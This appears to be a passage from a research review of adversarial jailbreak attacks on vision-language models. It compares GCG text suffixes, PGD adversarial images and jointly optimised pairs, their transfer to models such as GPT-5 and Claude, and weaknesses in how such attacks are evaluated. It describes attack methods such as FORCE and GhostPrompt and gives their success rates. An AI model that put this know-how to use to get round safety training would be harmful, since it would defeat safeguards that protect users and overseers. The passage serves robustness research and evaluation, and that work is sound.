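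| LLaVA-13B | 10% | 24% | 46% |

On the source model, the pair did only five points better than GCG. An attacker could do at least as well by making two separate attempts, one with the GCG suffix and one with the image. If the two attacks fail independently, at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-0.75)(1-0.46)\approx 0.87,$$

which is higher than the pair's 80%. The failures probably overlap to some extent, so the true figure would be lower, but the result on LLaVA-7B doesn't show that the pair reached any new requests.

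LLaVA-13B provides much better evidence. The separate attacks succeeded on 10% and 24% of requests, so together they could have covered at most 34%, while the combined attack succeeded on 46%. If all three were tested on the same requests, only the combined attack succeeded on at least 12% of them. Attacks developed on MiniGPT-v2 and transferred to LLaVA-13B gave a similar result, with rates of 12%, 19% and 41%. Part of the gain may come from the extra gradients, which the separate attacks did not use. On the three smaller models, though, leaving these gradients out of either half of the search lowered the success rate by at most six points.

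Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler combination, pairing a finished GCG suffix with a separately made image. When they transferred this combination from MiniGPT-v2 to LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, it did better than either attack alone, whereas text and image attacks sometimes weaken each other on vision-language encoders. A suffix and image optimised together did better still on all five models in that comparison.

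The study's own single-input controls make the benefit look larger than it is. Wang and colleagues reran their method without the image, then without the suffix:

| Version of the method | LLaVA-7B | MiniGPT-v2 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 10% | 25% | 32% |
| Image only | 70% | 15% | 27% |
| Both | 80% | 55% | 64% |

These figures understate how well text alone can work on LLaVA-7B, where ordinary GCG succeeded 75% of the time in the same study. The reduced method may have done so badly because it used 10 tokens where GCG used 20, and apparently tried 128 candidates per step where GCG tried 512. With GCG as the text control, the image adds 5 points on LLaVA-7B instead of 70. The controls for transfer are also weak, reaching 25% and 15% on MiniGPT-v2, while the ordinary attacks reached 50% and 45%.

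*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of test for a harmless goal, making models reply "I am sorry" whatever the task. Removing any one of the text attack, the image attack or the joint optimisation weakened the method. Each part therefore contributes to this method, but results from a method designed for two inputs may not show how strong the best attack on one input can be.

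### Smaller changes to each input

Wang and colleagues optimised a suffix together with an image, using ten tokens for the suffix, half as many as GCG. They argue that a shorter suffix raises a prompt's perplexity less and is therefore harder to detect. But they put no limit on the changes to the image, so it may look nothing like a photograph.

*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) introduced MoST, a more direct test that limits the changes to both inputs. It uses an evolutionary search rather than gradients, repeatedly varying the altered inputs and keeping the best based only on the model's outputs. The changes resemble ordinary damage, such as blur, fog and compression in images, or misspellings, synonyms and words that sound alike in prompts (in one example, "elephant" becomes "ella font"). MoST also adds irrelevant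 strings before or after the instruction.

Weissl and colleagues tested how well Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL, InternVL3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni draw boxes around named objects in four kinds of scene, which gives 16 settings. They scored each box by intersection over union, the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. They used only pictures on which the model scored at least 0.5 before the attack. By the strictest criterion, the attack succeeded if the score fell below 0.25.

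Changing both the image and the text required significantly smaller text edits than changing the text alone in 12 of the 16 settings. For InternVL3.5 on pictures with several objects of one kind, the average edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.32 in the text-only attack to 0.08 in the joint attack. Success rates were similar, at 92.9% for text alone and 90.5% for both, with empty replies also counted as model failures. The joint attack changed the images about as much as the image-only attack did.

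The joint attack didn't succeed more often than text alone, however. Their success rates differed significantly in only one setting, where text alone did better by the loosest criterion. Some of these comparisons could have detected only very large differences. Kimi-VL, for instance, located the objects well enough in only 13 of the 100 unaltered pictures with several objects of one kind.

The smaller text edits are also partly a result of the search design. Each attack had the same limit on total changes, which a text-only attack could use entirely on the prompt but a joint attack had to divide between the prompt and the image. The joint attack changed the text significantly less than the text-only attack in 13 settings, but changed the image significantly less than the image-only attack in only four. For the most part, it replaced some of the text edits with changes to the image.

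Weissl and colleagues also combine damage and subtlety in a single score:

$$\frac{T_0-T_M}{T_0}\left(1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}a_m\right).$$

Here $T_0$ and $T_M$ are the model's accuracy before and after the attack, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of inputs that the attacker changed, and $a_m$ is the size of the change to input $m$. Joint attacks never scored significantly worse than single-input attacks, and they scored significantly better than text-only attacks in six settings. But because the score averages the sizes of the changes, an attacker can raise it by changing more. For example, a text edit of size 0.3 that reduces accuracy to zero scores 0.7. If the attacker keeps that edit and adds an image change of size 0.1, the average change falls to 0.2 and the score rises to 0.8.

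Weissl and colleagues collected 2,976 human judgements on 144 altered inputs. Participants found the input clear enough to do the task in 60% to 76% of cases, depending on which model it had been made for. On the inputs they found clear, their average accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.54, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models. They agreed only slightly about which inputs were clear, scoring 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These results pool the three kinds of attack, so they don't show whether the smaller text edits made joint attacks easier to read.

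### Carrying over to other models

The strongest argument for adding text would be that it transfers between models when images don't. Schaeffer and colleagues made universal adversarial images that worked on their source models but on almost no other models. To find out why, they compared two models that began with identical weights. One was trained in a single stage. The other was trained in two stages, the first adjusting only the connector between the image encoder and the language model, and the second adjusting the connector and the language model together. Images made on the one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage model. Even images optimised on eight close relatives of the two-stage model failed on it, though the same approach worked well on other targets. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that transfer depends heavily on how the connector passes image features to the language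 model.

They also suggested that images give the attacker too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take

$$160{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{104}$$

forms. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ images. With so many to choose from, the search may find one that exploits a separate quirk in each of eight source models and nothing that they share with a ninth. That can't be the full explanation, because images offer the same freedom to someone attacking a classifier, and adversarial images do transfer between classifiers.

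*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that attacks can transfer when they act on data that models share, but not when they act on representations that each model has learned for itself, which would explain both cases. Any language model can process a text suffix, whereas an adversarial image reaches the language model as soft tokens that depend on each vision-language model's own connector. To test the text side, the study optimised GCG suffixes on vision-language models without image input, then tried the suffixes on 14 others with various language models and image encoders.

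Lin and colleagues looked instead at how fragile the images are. On the source model, the loss for a successful image was close to zero, but shifting the pixels by 0.03 in the direction that most hurt the attack raised the loss above 0.28, enough to make the attack fail. Changing the model's weights by as little as 0.0002 could have the same effect. The attack also depended more on fine detail in the image as the search went on. FORCE, their modified PGD, therefore looks for images whose near neighbours also work, and weakens fine detail when the attack depends on it more than on coarser features.

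This helped most on models where PGD already transferred. With up to 100 images per request, the success rate rose from 84% to 92% on InstructBLIP and from 53% to 64% on Idefics3, but only from 5% to 11% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 1% to 2% on Llama-3.2-Vision. Lin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 70% on three commercial models from 2025, but success rates with FORCE remained low across three sets of requests, at 1% to 3% on GPT-5, 1% to 5% on Claude Sonnet 4, and 6% to 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

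Zini and colleagues argue that an image made to mislead an open image encoder can be used against any system that uses the same encoder. This does not necessarily contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, whose images failed to transfer between such systems, because those images had to make the model comply with a request rather than just misdescribe a picture.

Suffixes can also fail to transfer. Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, which includes the work on FORCE, found that text attacks, like image attacks, often overfit to their source model. Wang and colleagues found that suffixes, images and pairs made on MiniGPT-v2 each succeeded on at most 4% of requests to GPT-4o, even when the prompt contained up to three examples of successful attacks. Text has transferred better than images on some open models,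 but there is little evidence that it gives an attacker much access to commercial ones.

Text has another advantage, which is that one prompt can be reused with different pictures. *GhostPrompt* (2026) optimises a prompt for this purpose by solving a problem of the form

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{v}\,\mathcal{L}(v,\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is a table of token probabilities and $v$ an image. The search looks for varied images on which the current prompt does badly, then adjusts the prompt to work on those as well. It uses Gumbel-softmax to make the text differentiable, as GBDA does, and includes penalties that keep the prompt coherent. The images serve only as training material.

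### What a fair test needs

Giving GCG and PGD equal compute is difficult because GCG uses most of it on trial runs, while PGD needs a backward pass at every step. Wang and colleagues ran GCG at its default settings and the image attack for 5,000 steps. Their joint search used about half as many trial runs and half as many image steps, but it also computed several extra gradients at every step. A fairer test would give each attack the same time on the same hardware. It would also allow the same number of attempts per request, because PGD's success on LLaVA-v1.6 more than doubled when it used 100 images instead of one.

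Studies of joint attacks should state both the text and image budgets, and preferably vary them. Success rates for several suffix lengths at several pixel limits would show how much image change has the same effect as an added token. Ren and colleagues varied both the number of changed words and the pixel limit in their tests on CLIP. This comparison isn't possible if a joint attack can change the image without limit.

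Tests of a joint attack should compare it with the best available text-only and image-only attacks, as well as with versions of the joint method that have a part removed. They should also include the two single-input attacks prepared separately and then combined, and report which requests each attack succeeded on. A control with an unaltered image and an unaltered request is just as important, because Rahmatullaev and colleagues found that LLaVA complies with some harmful requests without any attack. Lin and colleagues' tables don't include this control.

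The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two attacks. When Wang and colleagues transferred attacks from MiniGPT-v2 to LLaVA-13B, a check for stock refusals gave GCG a success rate of 73% and the joint attack 52%. When they used GPT-4 to judge whether the replies did what was asked, the rates were 12% for GCG and 41% for the joint attack. They found that long suffixes could obscure the request or make a model answer in another language, and the refusal check counts such replies as successes.

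Lin and colleagues used both a refusal check and a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies, which is stricter than using either alone. But in the example they print for GPT-5, the reply to a request about embezzlement is safety advice about cannabis. That may be a mistake in the figure, but if such a reply was counted as a success, one would be enough to produce a 1% success rate on 100 requests.
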